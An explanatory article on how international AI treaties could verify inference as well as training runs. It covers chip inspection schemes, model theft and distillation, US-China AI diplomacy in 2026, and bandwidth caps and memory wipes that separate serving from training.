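# Extending AI treaty verification from training runs to inference workloads

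## How a treaty would check training, and why a stolen or copied model escapes the check

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how they build or use the most capable AI systems. Verification is how each state would check whether the others comply. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, but researchers have worked for several years on how inspectors could check compliance with one. Most of their proposals aim to detect training, the computation that sets or changes the numbers inside a model. Some researchers would also check inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs without changing those numbers. They would add these checks because a state can avoid training altogether by stealing the file that contains a trained model, or avoid most of it by training its own model on another model's answers.

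### What a model is and what it costs to make

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers a developer adjusts during training are its weights, also called parameters. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of a word in English. The model predicts the next token, and software compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The leading developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. During inference, the weights don't change. The model takes in a user's text and produces one new token, the software appends that token to the text, and the cycle repeats.

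Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how many weights the models have, so this section assumes a round figure of a trillion. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, a trillion weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and the necessary chips can run the model.

Producing the file takes a great deal of computing. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token: two to make the guess and four to work out and apply the correction. Inference needs only the first two. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers often use as a unit of AI computing power, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual in training, and a large run might get 40% of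 that. At that rate, the run would occupy 35,000 chips for about 100 days. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which lowers the total, but the run still needs a large building full of machines for weeks or months.

### Checking a training run

Training verification relies on that footprint. In outline, a treaty would have states count their AI chips, set a threshold, measured in training operations, above which rules apply, and let inspectors compare the records of each large run with what the chips actually did.

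The detailed version of this idea goes back to Shavit (2023). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from the company DeepMind, describes a prover and a verifier. The prover is the company or state that must show its data center complies, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks. Shavit assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant, so the system has to make hidden violations likely to be detected. He models the system on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, and inspectors have to tell the two uses apart without shutting down the nuclear power industry. AI chips pose a similar problem because a forbidden training run and a harmless one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

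In Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. In the data center, the prover keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. An inspector later picks chips at random and asks the prover to match each snapshot to a transcript. The two parties then use a secure procedure that keeps the contents confidential to check that training according to the transcript would have produced the snapshot. A snapshot with no valid transcript points to a run that the prover did not report.

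Random inspection can work even if the inspector examines fairly few chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a prover's chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all of them. But this calculation holds only if the inspector samples from a complete list of the prover's chips, so Shavit would also track chips through the supply chain to prevent anyone from holding more than they report.

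The transcripts contain trade secrets, so a prover will not want to hand them over. The verifier will not want to accept a record that the prover could rewrite just before an inspection. A commitment addresses both problems. It is a short digital fingerprint, or hash, which a standard formula computes from a file of any length. Under the widely used formula SHA-256, the hash of "hello" is a string of 64 characters that starts with 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3 and bears no resemblance to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash.

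The prover can give the verifier the hash of a transcript on the day of the run and keep the transcript itself. If the record is short or easy to guess, the prover first adds a string of random characters so that the verifier cannot discover it by hashing guesses until one matches. Months later, the two sides can open the transcript in a secure setting and compute its hash again. A match shows that the transcript is the one from that day, but not that it is true. The prover could have committed to a false transcript, so Shavit's inspectors also test whether the transcript leads to the snapshot.

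With these pieces in place, a verifier could enforce varied rules, such as a ceiling on total operations, a ban on certain training data, or a limit on how well the finished model may score on an agreed test. Shavit acknowledged that by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Inspectors can therefore reliably detect only training runs too large to be done on those chips.

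Much of the later work considers a wider range of verification methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed, describes six largely independent layers of evidence. One is security features inside the chips. Two use equipment outside the chips, with one intercepting the data that passes between them and the other using sensors to measure such things as power use. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues judge that the whistleblower programs and interviews could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research and testing is done.

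### What theft and distillation leave out

Shavit also identified the gap that matters most for inference, which is that once a large run has produced a model, its weights "may from then on be copied undetectably". He placed the spread of such copies outside the scope of his work. His proposal addresses whether anyone creates the dangerous model.

A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits, which takes roughly two hours to copy over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second, and under 15 minutes over a ten-gigabit data center link. The thief performs no training operations, so the theft adds nothing to the total that a training threshold limits. The transcripts from the thief's own data centers can be complete and accurate, and every snapshot can match, because the model was trained in someone else's data center.

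Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. American developers have accused Chinese competitors of doing this. Distillation does use some training computation, and the amount depends on where the copier starts. Suppose a treaty set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and the copier wants a model of 100 billion weights, a tenth the size of the original. The estimates below use the same rule of thumb and chip speed as before.

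| Route to the model | Training operations | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 35,000 H100s for 100 days |
| Train a new 100-billion-weight model on 2 trillion tokens of the original's answers | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 H100s for 35 days |
| Adapt an existing 100-billion-weight model with 10 billion tokens of answers | 6 × 10²¹ | 100 H100s for under two days |
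| Copy the weights file | none | none |

Only the top row crosses the threshold. Training a new model on the original's answers reaches about an eighth of it, and adapting an existing model reaches less than a thousandth.

Generating the answers also takes computing, but if the copier buys them through a public service, the original's owner supplies it. At ten dollars per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $100,000, which a company could easily afford. Two trillion tokens cost $20 million and create traffic that the seller would have a good chance of noticing, so a copier who wants to avoid detection is more likely to adapt an existing model. However, operation counts do not measure the quality of the copy. A short run on 10 billion tokens may transfer skill at programming or mathematics but leave out much of the original's general knowledge, and a copier who wants the whole range will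 have to spend more.

A treaty could lower the threshold to catch distillation, but the threshold would have to fall by a factor of more than 1,000 to cover the smallest case in the table. It would then also cover work that universities and small companies do on rented machines. Shavit limited his scheme to large runs on specialized chips partly for a related reason. He thought that enforcing rules on every use of a model would require governments to monitor citizens' personal computers, which he rejected on ethical grounds.

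A stolen model is of no use until somebody runs it, so inference looks like the natural next place to check. Shavit observed that consumer graphics cards can run trained models, which was true of many models in 2023 and remains true of small ones. A one-terabyte model needs more hardware. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone take up 13 chips, which in practice means two standard servers of eight chips each. The training run used 35,000 chips, whereas a state that wanted a stolen model for one team of weapons designers or hackers could hide the two servers in a small room.

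Running a stolen model on a large scale takes far more hardware. At two operations per weight per token, 10 billion tokens a day require 2 × 10²² operations, or about 2,300 chips running at a tenth of their top speed. A state that uses a stolen model across its economy or armed forces therefore needs installations large enough that inspectors might learn of them. The case for inference checks is strongest for this sort of use and weak for a model running on two servers.

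### Four things a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, which show where inference checks would fit. The division depends on what a state has declared, meaning reported for checking, preferably by technical means that keep the contents confidential. A declared data center is one that the prover has reported and opened to agreed checks. An unreported data center is undeclared, and it becomes a suspect site once the verifier has grounds to think it exists.

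| Subgoal | Question about training | Question about inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: declared uses are accurate | Did the declared run produce this model? | Did the declared model produce these outputs? |
| 1B: declared uses comply | Do the data, the operations and the finished model stay within the rules? | Does the treaty allow this model to run, and for this purpose? |
| 2A: declared clusters have no hidden uses | Did chips listed as busy with other work train a model? | Did chips run a model that the prover left out of its records? |
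| 2B: no undeclared clusters exist | Is there a hidden site that could train a model? | Is there a hidden site that could run one? |

Baker and colleagues already include a model's outputs in subgoal 1A, so checks on inference need no new framework. One rule they have in mind would let states deploy a powerful model widely only after tests have found its risks manageable. An inspector cannot enforce that rule from training records alone, because the records do not show which model the data center put into service afterwards.

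Inference checks mainly serve 1A and 2A. For 1A, they provide evidence that the model named in the records is the one that answered. For 2A, they help account for a data center's full capacity. This also helps verify training, because a prover could otherwise report a forbidden training run as ordinary customer traffic. The checks help with 1B only indirectly, since they establish which model is running, but someone still has to test that model or compare it with a list. They don't help with 2B, because a monitoring device in a declared building gives no information about undeclared ones. Verifiers have to look for those using intelligence, chip counts and informants.

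If a thief runs a stolen model at a declared site under a false description, checks for 1A or 2A might expose the lie. If the thief runs it at a hidden site, detection depends entirely on 2B, which is harder to meet for inference than for training because the site can be much smaller. Baker and colleagues analyze only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. That scope includes the 2,300 chips in the earlier example if they run for long enough, but not the 16 chips that are enough for a small team.

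### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about limits of this kind. China's Commerce Ministry announced that they held a first dialogue on the subject in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, President Trump and President Xi met in Washington and agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom's Greek-language report, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), noted that the two governments had not specified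 which incidents would require its use or what information they would share.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could one day help with subgoal 1B, because two states that test models differently will struggle to agree on whether one of them complies. An incident channel is further from verification because each side decides what to report.

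It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due in November took place. A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November and said preparations were under way within the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as upcoming.

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule applies to inference, because it concerns how armed forces use models they already have. An inspector could check every training run in both countries without learning whether either of them follows it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appears in no written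 statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The two governments also differ on what should come next. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. The governments are also in dispute over chips, which any training treaty would have to count. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US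 relations* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

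## The case for verifying training and chips only

A treaty could follow Shavit's proposal by counting chips and checking large training runs, while leaving inference alone. Existing rules also focus on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked American executive order, and Britain's voluntary code. All three use training computation as their trigger, and none attaches a duty to inference. Under the AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

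Few researchers argue that a treaty should exclude inference permanently. The best arguments for a training-only treaty come from writers who were making narrower points, and several of them expect inference to matter later.

### Few large sites against many small ones

Inference is easier to split across sites than a large training run, because each request is separate and any site with a copy of the model can answer it. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and the power grid, describes inference fleets as many smaller installations, typically of 10 to 30 megawatts each, in shared commercial buildings and city clusters. They look like ordinary commercial or light-industrial customers to a grid operator. Inference could move to thousands of small sites close to users if response time becomes the main concern, though the paper considers a mix of local sites and regional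 hubs more likely.

Training and inference also have different customers. A company that rents a training cluster is large and easy to identify, and it stays for a long time. Inference consists of many small requests, many of them generated by software, and Ansari notes that checking individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that checking training runs does not. Most AI computing also goes into running models rather than training them, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

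A treaty that covers only training can also work with a less accurate chip count. Suppose a state owns a million H100s and inspectors miss 1% of them. The trillion-weight training run described earlier would take almost a year on those 10,000 chips, which gives intelligence agencies time to notice. From the first day, the same chips could hold more than 600 copies of a finished model of that size.

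Even so, a training-only treaty has to account for inference sites. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site holds around 7,000 chips. If its owner switched them all to training, they would pass 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that most chips that run AI can also train it, so states would need some way to check an owner's claim to be doing only inference. MIRI is a nonprofit which argues that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

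Article VII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would let an international agency restrict the connections between chips to tell permitted inference from prohibited training. If no method gave the agency enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors under a training-only treaty would therefore visit many of the same buildings as they would under a treaty that also covered inference. They would check only whether the chips were training a model, and would not need to know which model was answering requests or what people asked it.

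### Daley's case for warning

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article for the defense publication War on the Rocks, Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes how such a treaty might work. In his reference case, the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set number of operations on covered chips, and any undeclared run above that threshold is a violation. National law requires laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and asks for access to a site if it finds evidence of a breach.

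The agreement sets no ceiling on what either side may build. Daley calls this arrangement reciprocal warning. He considers it a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities but still useful, because both countries can go on developing AI while reducing the harm a surprise would do. The bargain depends on neither country expecting a short lead to become permanent, because a country that thought it could win outright would have little reason to warn its rival.

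Monitoring training can provide early warning because a large run requires chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. By the time inference begins, the model already exists. Daley insists on early detection because a warning comes too late if the verifier discovers a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

His historical example is the nuclear test-ban negotiations of early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they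 signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

An advocate of a training-only treaty could cite this as a precedent, since the parties reached agreement by leaving out the tests that needed intrusive checks. But both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

Daley's central claim is that the problems of verification make one another worse. A state that fears what inspectors might infer about its laboratories and armed forces will restrict the data it shares. The other side is then less sure that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which renews the first state's fear. Better analysis of the data doesn't break the cycle, because software that detects a prohibited run can also extract secrets from records of permitted work. Daley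 concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

He does not apply this argument to inference, but someone easily could. Training records contain a developer's secrets, and inference records also contain its customers' requests. A verifier who asked for both would give the other side more to fear at the start of the cycle.

Still, the argument rests on the history of arms control, and no AI negotiation has yet gone far enough to test it. Daley thinks states could slow the cycle if, before committing to firm positions, they jointly tested what each monitoring method detects and what sensitive information it exposes. He also accepts that training computation is not a "permanent proxy" for what a model can do. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, can gain new abilities from extra inference without a new training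 run.

### Finding every copy

Another argument is that inference is hard to check completely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report published by MIRI, calls monitoring inference critical to many treaty goals but difficult, because the verifier must know about every running copy of the model and the agreed oversight must apply to each one. A verifier could monitor 99 copies and still learn nothing about the hundredth, whereas a single training run produced them all.

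The approach that Scher and Thiergart find most promising avoids the search. The developer keeps the weights in the data center where it trained the model, or in a few others, under security strict enough to stop any copy from leaving, and the verifier monitors those sites. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop. The hardest requirement is making the security hold against insiders too, including the government that hosts the data center, so the countries might have to work on it together.

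They also consider putting nearly all the world's AI chips under controls that allow them to run only approved models, which they estimate would take two to six years. They think this might be feasible but very difficult if a model needed more than about 64 leading chips to run, and probably impossible if it ran on consumer hardware. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example needs 16 H100s, so it falls between these two cases.

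Securing model weights against theft would weaken the case for checking inference elsewhere, but it would not stop distillation or help with weights that have already gotten out. Training is also hard to verify. Scher and Thiergart judge it difficult to confirm even that a known data center is not carrying out a large training run. One method is to repeat part of the declared work on computers that both countries trust, but they call such computers "a tall order." They chose to concentrate on training but say that international coordination may later need to focus on inference.

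### Keeping existing AI in use

Most inference is ordinary commerce, so a rule that slowed it down would burden people who have nothing to do with weapons or secret laboratories. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replied in August with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, which also sets out five criteria for choosing among policies. Under the criterion relevant here, a policy should slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.

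If pacing became necessary, the institute would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work, inference and new applications. Inference would grow under this plan, so an inspection system that made it slow or expensive would defeat part of the plan's purpose.

The criterion rules out only burdensome checks. The Institute for Progress itself wants government and industry to build data centers capable of verifiable inference, and its list of technologies to develop includes spot checks, in which a trusted system automatically re-runs a small sample of the work. It says that none of these technologies is mature and that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on them. A state that wanted a treaty next year would therefore have a practical reason to ask for less verification.

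### Objections to any treaty at all

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said on Fox News in September 2026 that AI differs from the Cold War because it would be impossible to check whether China kept its word. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

If Sacks is right, a training-only treaty fails like every other kind, so its advocates can't use his claim against inference checks. The remarks reported by the Associated Press include no technical reason for the claim. In May he had been open to limited talks, saying in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* that the two countries might have some interests in common. The two positions are compatible, since governments can talk without verifying anything.

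The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, has a more developed objection. NIPP (2026) calls it a category error to apply arms control, which relies on counting and capping weapons, to a general-purpose technology. It sees the real competition as being over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a serious objection to a cap on "AI," but less of one to an agreement about large training runs, which inspectors would check mainly by counting chips.

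Some researchers are more hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes under deliberately pessimistic assumptions that states could, within a few years, verify rules on both the development and the deployment of AI in data centers. This would take a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware, and nobody has yet made that effort. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust. That answers the first half of Sacks's complaint, but answering the second half requires building a system that works.

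### What a training-only treaty would miss

The main objection to the training-only position is that a state can run a model it never trained, a gap that Shavit identified. In Daley's reference case, a state that steals the weights has no training run to declare, so its rival gets no warning.

Aggregate figures, such as the operations spent on training a model or the share of computing that goes to inference, don't help much either. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya (2026) expects them to reveal too little about compliance with rules that the United States and China might plausibly want. One such rule would require approval before any AI system goes into service, even inside the company or agency that built it. Another would ban certain uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Cankaya instead proposes recording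 evidence of every workload and re-running random samples.

Suppose two data centers each truthfully report 10% training and 90% inference. One serves an approved model to hospitals and the other serves a stolen model to military hackers. Inspectors couldn't distinguish them by these totals. Cankaya's draft invites criticism and reports no test of a working system, but this part of his argument doesn't depend on one. He does assume that the treaty restricts which models may run or what they may be used for. If two states want only Daley's warning, the totals are much more useful.

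A second problem will grow even if nobody steals anything. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a rapid increase in the computing used to run models could derail governance by training thresholds. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or tries many answers, so the second model would escape rules that apply above 10²⁵. Ord also expects this trend to make securing a model's weights less important. A thief who needs a great deal of inference to get good results gains little from the weights without the chips. Counting chips therefore becomes more valuable, even as the training threshold becomes less so.

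### What each side has to show

A defender of a training-only treaty has to show that theft and distillation would rarely give a state a dangerous model, or that a chip count would keep the use of such models small. Strong security around the weights would help prevent theft, if it held against the host government. The defender also needs a reliable way to tell training from inference at sites that could do either. Daley's cycle of suspicion strengthens the case for a training-only treaty only if inference checks would worsen the cycle noticeably more than training checks already do. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

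Advocates of inference checks have more to prove about the technology. Ansari rated 20 methods for governing inference. Fifteen use technology that is already sold commercially, but he rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgments and were not tested by attacking real systems. Baker and colleagues had similar doubts about technical checks in general, so Ansari's ratings don't show that training checks would work better.

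The advocates also have to deal with undeclared data centers. In a comment on the LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that Cankaya's design fails if a state can build data centers unknown to the verifier. The reply agreed that this was a very important problem but treated it as outside the draft's scope. The advocates therefore need to show that enough prohibited use would have to take place in declared data centers to justify checking everyone else's use.

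## Physical limits that let chips serve models but not train them

Some proposals would make it easier to tell training from inference by altering the data center itself. If engineers remove or restrict the equipment that large training runs depend on, the site can still answer requests but can train a large model only very slowly. Inspectors would then check cables, machines and traffic volumes, and the owner would not have to reveal its weights, code or customers' requests.

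AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes limits of this kind in its plan, called Plan A. The forecasting group published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China trace almost all existing AI chips, move them to licensed data centers and let each other's auditors in. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The post's author wrote some of the scenario's text and has recommended grants to organizations working on the technology. MIRI's technical governance team has also worked on such limits. Cankaya lists memory wipes and resource accounting among the extra defenses in his design.

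### Why training needs faster connections

A data center keeps its AI chips in racks, cabinets that typically hold several dozen chips connected by very fast wiring. Other cables connect the racks. In a large training run, each rack or group of racks holds a copy of the model and processes different text. At each step, each copy computes a gradient, the full set of corrections to the weights. The copies have to combine their gradients before the next step, or their weights will diverge. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per correction, each copy sends and receives about a terabyte per step.

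Copies that only answer requests don't need to exchange anything. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), which a member of MIRI's team supervised, estimates how much more data training moves than serving does for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per correction, the model's gradient is 1.34 terabytes. If each step takes ten seconds, sending and receiving gradients averages about 270 gigabytes per second. A machine with 72 chips serving the same model might handle 720,000 tokens per second, or 1.4 megabytes per second at two bytes per token, so training needs nearly 200,000 times as much bandwidth.

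### Removing the fast network and capping the rest

The first measure is to unplug the fast cables between racks. Developers might have to rewrite their serving software so that no conversation depends on data in another rack, but inference could otherwise continue much as before. This is not enough to prevent training, because racks also have a second network that carries requests and answers. In a modern data center, that network may be only several times slower than the fast cables.

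The second measure is therefore a limiter that holds traffic on each rack's remaining connection below an agreed rate. The limiter only has to count bytes, so the traffic can stay encrypted. At 10 megabytes per second, sending a one-terabyte update takes 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Limit per rack | One-terabyte update (a trillion weights at 8 bits) | 3-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
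| 400 GB/s, a typical fast network | 2.5 seconds | under a hundredth of a second |
| 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours | 24 seconds |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 50 minutes |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 8 hours |

A large training run involves thousands of updates. At 10 megabytes per second, even 1,000 updates would take more than three years if the developer did not change its methods.

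The lowest figure in the table comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. Its author bases the estimate on Google, which had computing power equal to about 3 million H100s in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. If a rack holds about 100 H100-equivalents, that averages about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, per rack per second. He therefore regards 100 kilobytes per rack per second as close to the lowest cap that would not restrict inference.

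However, this is an average over all of Google's chips, including any that were idle or doing other work. The busy machine in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate needs 14 times the proposed cap of 100 kilobytes per second, so the cap would leave most of its capacity unused. A higher, more practical cap would weaken the protection against training.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two connected machines, each with two Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100. When they trained a model with 8 billion weights across both machines, traffic between them averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. A second model with a different design produced similar traffic. Text inference averaged around 10 kilobytes per second. They also tested images and video, since these larger outputs might exceed a limit designed for text. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second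 and short videos stayed lower, because the chips spend so long computing each one.

The proposed limit is one megabyte per second. All the inference tests stayed under it except when the machines first loaded a model, which caused a brief burst far above the limit. A treaty would need an exception for loading. The proposed exception would send the weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the model is allowed before passing it on.

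The result supports the basic idea, but the test used only four chips, and commercial services spread one model over dozens of chips in ways it did not cover. The monitor was also ordinary software on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A treaty would need limiters that the prover can't alter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has built a prototype that uses programmable network hardware to cap the traffic of a single tray of chips.

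### Training with less communication

Bandwidth limits rely on the assumption that training needs constant communication, and researchers have been reducing that need for years, mostly so that people can train models over the internet. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without communicating with the other groups, and then the groups average their changes.

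Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran DiLoCo on their 8-billion-weight model and had the two machines exchange changes every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which were easy to detect.

Detecting a training run is easier than preventing it. Under a hard cap of one megabyte per second, the DiLoCo run would need 28 hours to transfer its 100 gigabytes. The ordinary run moved 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes per second, so it must have lasted roughly an hour and a half. If the DiLoCo run would take about as long without a cap, the cap would slow it by a factor of around 20, well short of the 100-fold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard as prohibitive.

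Later methods also compress the updates that the groups send. In a controlled comparison, SparseLoCo trained a model with 2 billion weights in 16 copies. The copies exchanged updates every 50 steps, at a sixteenth of the usual size, and the result was as good as ordinary training. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained in about 20 copies. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, with each update compressed to 1/146 of its size at full precision.

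If that compression worked equally well for a trillion weights, each update would shrink from 4 terabytes to 27 gigabytes. A rack limited to 10 megabytes per second would need 46 minutes to send it. The thirty training steps between updates take only 5 minutes at ten seconds each, so training would run about ten times slower than normal, or about 90 times slower at one megabyte per second.

Nobody knows whether the method works at that size. Covenant-72B reportedly performs about as well as a Llama model of similar size from 2023, but its developers did not train the same model in the ordinary way for comparison. A leading training run would need thousands of copies, not 20. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized run so far at about 0.1% of the scale of leading models. That small scale is only moderately reassuring,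 because developers with fast networks have had little reason to try anything larger.

### Pods sized for one model

A stricter design limits memory as well as traffic. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, proposes dividing a data center into pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. Its example pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips that together have 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. Lucid estimates that one of the largest current models has 6 trillion weights, which take up 6 terabytes at one byte each. The remaining memory holds the conversations in progress.

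Training takes more memory than inference because the chips also store gradients and a record of past corrections. Lucid assumes 8 to 16 bytes per weight for all of this. Training a new model ten times larger than the permitted one would need 480 to 960 terabytes, or the memory of 36 to 71 pods. Those pods would have to communicate constantly through slow connections.

Lucid would limit each pod to 125 megabytes per second, averaged over a minute. It calculates that a pod at full capacity needs at most 5 or 6 megabytes per second for text, and 30 to 60 if users send many images. A router would assign each incoming request to a random pod, and pods could not contact each other directly. This makes it hard to train one model across several pods, because no pod can reliably reach a particular other pod.

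The hardest requirement for the AI company is that pods may only run inference. Many current systems search the web or run programs while they work on an answer. Under Lucid's design, the model would send a search request out of the pod, a separate machine would run the search, and the result would come back as a new request, possibly to a different pod. Lucid expects ordinary text services to adapt fairly easily. Researchers who experiment with a model or adjust it while it runs would have to move much of that work elsewhere.

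Lucid estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times. An AI research tool produced the analysis behind these numbers, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it. The estimates also depend directly on the cap, so a cap ten times looser would reduce the minimum from 350 to 35.

The design does much less to prevent the training of smaller models, as Lucid acknowledges. By its figures, one pod has enough memory to train a model of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion weights without communicating with any other pod, but the trillion-weight run described earlier would take it about 13 years. Limits on traffic between pods do little to prevent distillation, because one pod could train a new 100-billion-weight model on 2 trillion tokens of another model's answers in about seven weeks, or adapt an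 existing model with 10 billion tokens in around six hours.

### Wiping memory

If a rack trained slowly for weeks, the changes to the model would build up in its memory, but periodic wipes would erase them. In the method Amodo Design has tested, the verifier sends the rack a short random key, and the rack uses the key to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory, overwriting whatever was there. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows too little time to recalculate them or fetch them from another machine. Correct answers show that the memory is full of the verifier's numbers. Afterwards, the owner reloads an approved model's weights through a fast channel that doesn't count toward the traffic limit.

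The time limit determines how hard the numbers must be to calculate. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* assumes that a question and its answer take one millisecond to travel between verifier and rack. The firm's processor could do 40,900 calculations in that time, so its engineers made every number depend on a chain of at least 65,536 calculations. Because of these chains, their first method had to calculate more than 2,000 numbers for each one it kept, and filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel greatly reduced the time. From tests on H200 chips, the firm estimates that wiping a tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, excluding its disks.

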